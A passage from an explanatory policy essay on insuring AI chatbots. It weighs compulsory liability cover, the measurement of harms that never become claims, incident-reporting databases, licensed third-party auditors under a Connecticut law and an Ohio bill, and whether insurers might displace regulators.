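Other harms never become claims. The retailer's chatbot has 4,000 material failures a year, but only 20 lead to ordinary claims. Suppose each of the other 3,980 customers loses $50 and never complains. Their losses total $199,000 a year, about four times the $50,000 the insurer expects to pay out. A $60,000 filter that prevented every failure would save customers far more than it cost, but neither the retailer nor its insurer would save enough to cover the price.

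An insurer that wants to reward safety has to measure it separately from claims. It could test each chatbot before and after a new safeguard and count bad replies, including those nobody would sue over. For a companion app, the test should also count people the chatbot turns away without help. If claims fell but these results didn't change, that would suggest the company had only become harder to sue.

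### Whether to make insurance compulsory

Some experts want governments to require AI companies to buy insurance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed liability insurance modelled on the rules for nuclear power. The effect of such a requirement would depend heavily on which companies had to buy insurance and which losses it had to cover.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues against requiring many developers and deployers to each hold perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers competing to sell this cover might charge too little. They would spread their effort over thousands of policies and wait to learn about the risk from claims. Large developers would use captives, which are insurers they own, and everyone's policy would probably exclude the worst disasters.

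The paper's preferred policy would require a few leading developers to each carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would bar them from using captive insurers. Insurers would be unlikely to offer that much voluntarily. Governments could encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers sell the cover jointly if the developers refused. With so much money at stake, the resulting insurer would have to study the risk in advance instead of waiting for claims.

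That proposal would do little about the harms chatbots cause now. The requirement is limited to events such as attacks on infrastructure, so it would leave out wrong refunds, defamation and most individual deaths. The paper also argues that there is little need to require cover for small and medium accidents, because companies already want it and insurers have begun to sell it.

Its own reasoning supports one exception, for small companion apps that couldn't pay a $5 million judgment. Requiring only these apps to carry insurance would ensure that victims could collect at least some compensation. But insurers know too little to set a fair price, so they might charge so much that only large companies could stay in business, or so little that nobody learned anything from the premium. Companies might also protect themselves by turning away the people most in need of help, so the law would have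 to set a minimum standard for handling a crisis.

Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers will struggle to tell one AI company's risk from another's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* replies that insurers can demand specific safeguards, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. It adds that even a crude premium based on a company's size and industry could discourage it from expanding a dangerous product too quickly. But insurers would need to know which safeguards work, and a crude premium would slow down a careful company as much as a careless one.

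### Incident reports, standards and independent auditors

Better information would help whether or not insurance becomes compulsory. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents modelled on a confidential reporting system that NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. A similar system could collect reports of bad medical advice from chatbots, even when the customer noticed the mistake in time.

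CSIS proposes mandatory reporting only for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. A companion app might fall into neither category, so its maker could still choose not to report a user's death. The reports would also need to include usage figures, whose absence is the main weakness of today's incident databases.

Abraham and the law professor Catherine Sharkey think the concern about insuring AI is exaggerated. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that shared data would help this market develop sooner. But if AI insurance follows the same path as cyber insurance, the market could grow without making chatbots safer.

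CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations to audit AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS report. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five such organisations in a pilot from July 2027. A company can choose to have its system verified, and courts will give the result some weight as evidence. The state will license the auditors and check their independence, which addresses part of the concern about AIUC's overlapping roles.

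A bill in Ohio, still in committee as of early August 2026, would go much further. Courts would presume that a verified company was not liable for harms in the category the auditor had checked. An injured person could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as deliberately misleading the auditor. The bill would give companies a strong reason to pass the audit, but if the audit missed a danger, a family might lose its case against the maker of an unsafe chatbot. Claims and premiums would fall, and the audits would appear to have made chatbots safer even if they hadn't.

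### Whether insurance would displace regulation

Critics also fear that politicians would leave chatbot safety to insurers and never build the expertise to regulate it themselves. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable and don't have to consider harms that don't cause them losses. It replies that insurers have often acted faster than legislatures, particularly on cyber security. Speed alone is a weak argument, given how little cyber insurers achieved.

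Insurers might also lobby against new liability laws, which would increase their payouts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of the insurance lobby's influence. It also notes that insurers sometimes want stricter rules. American car insurers lobbied to make airbags compulsory, and nuclear operators supervised one another more effectively because a public regulator could step in.

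These are good examples of insurers and regulators working together, but they concern accidents that insurers had to pay for. Airbags reduced injuries that were already costing car insurers money. Chatbot insurers would have a similar reason to support rules that prevented lawsuits over suicide, but little reason to support a rule that saved thousands of customers $50 each. A consumer regulator could order the retailer to fix its refund answers even if no customer had ever made a claim.
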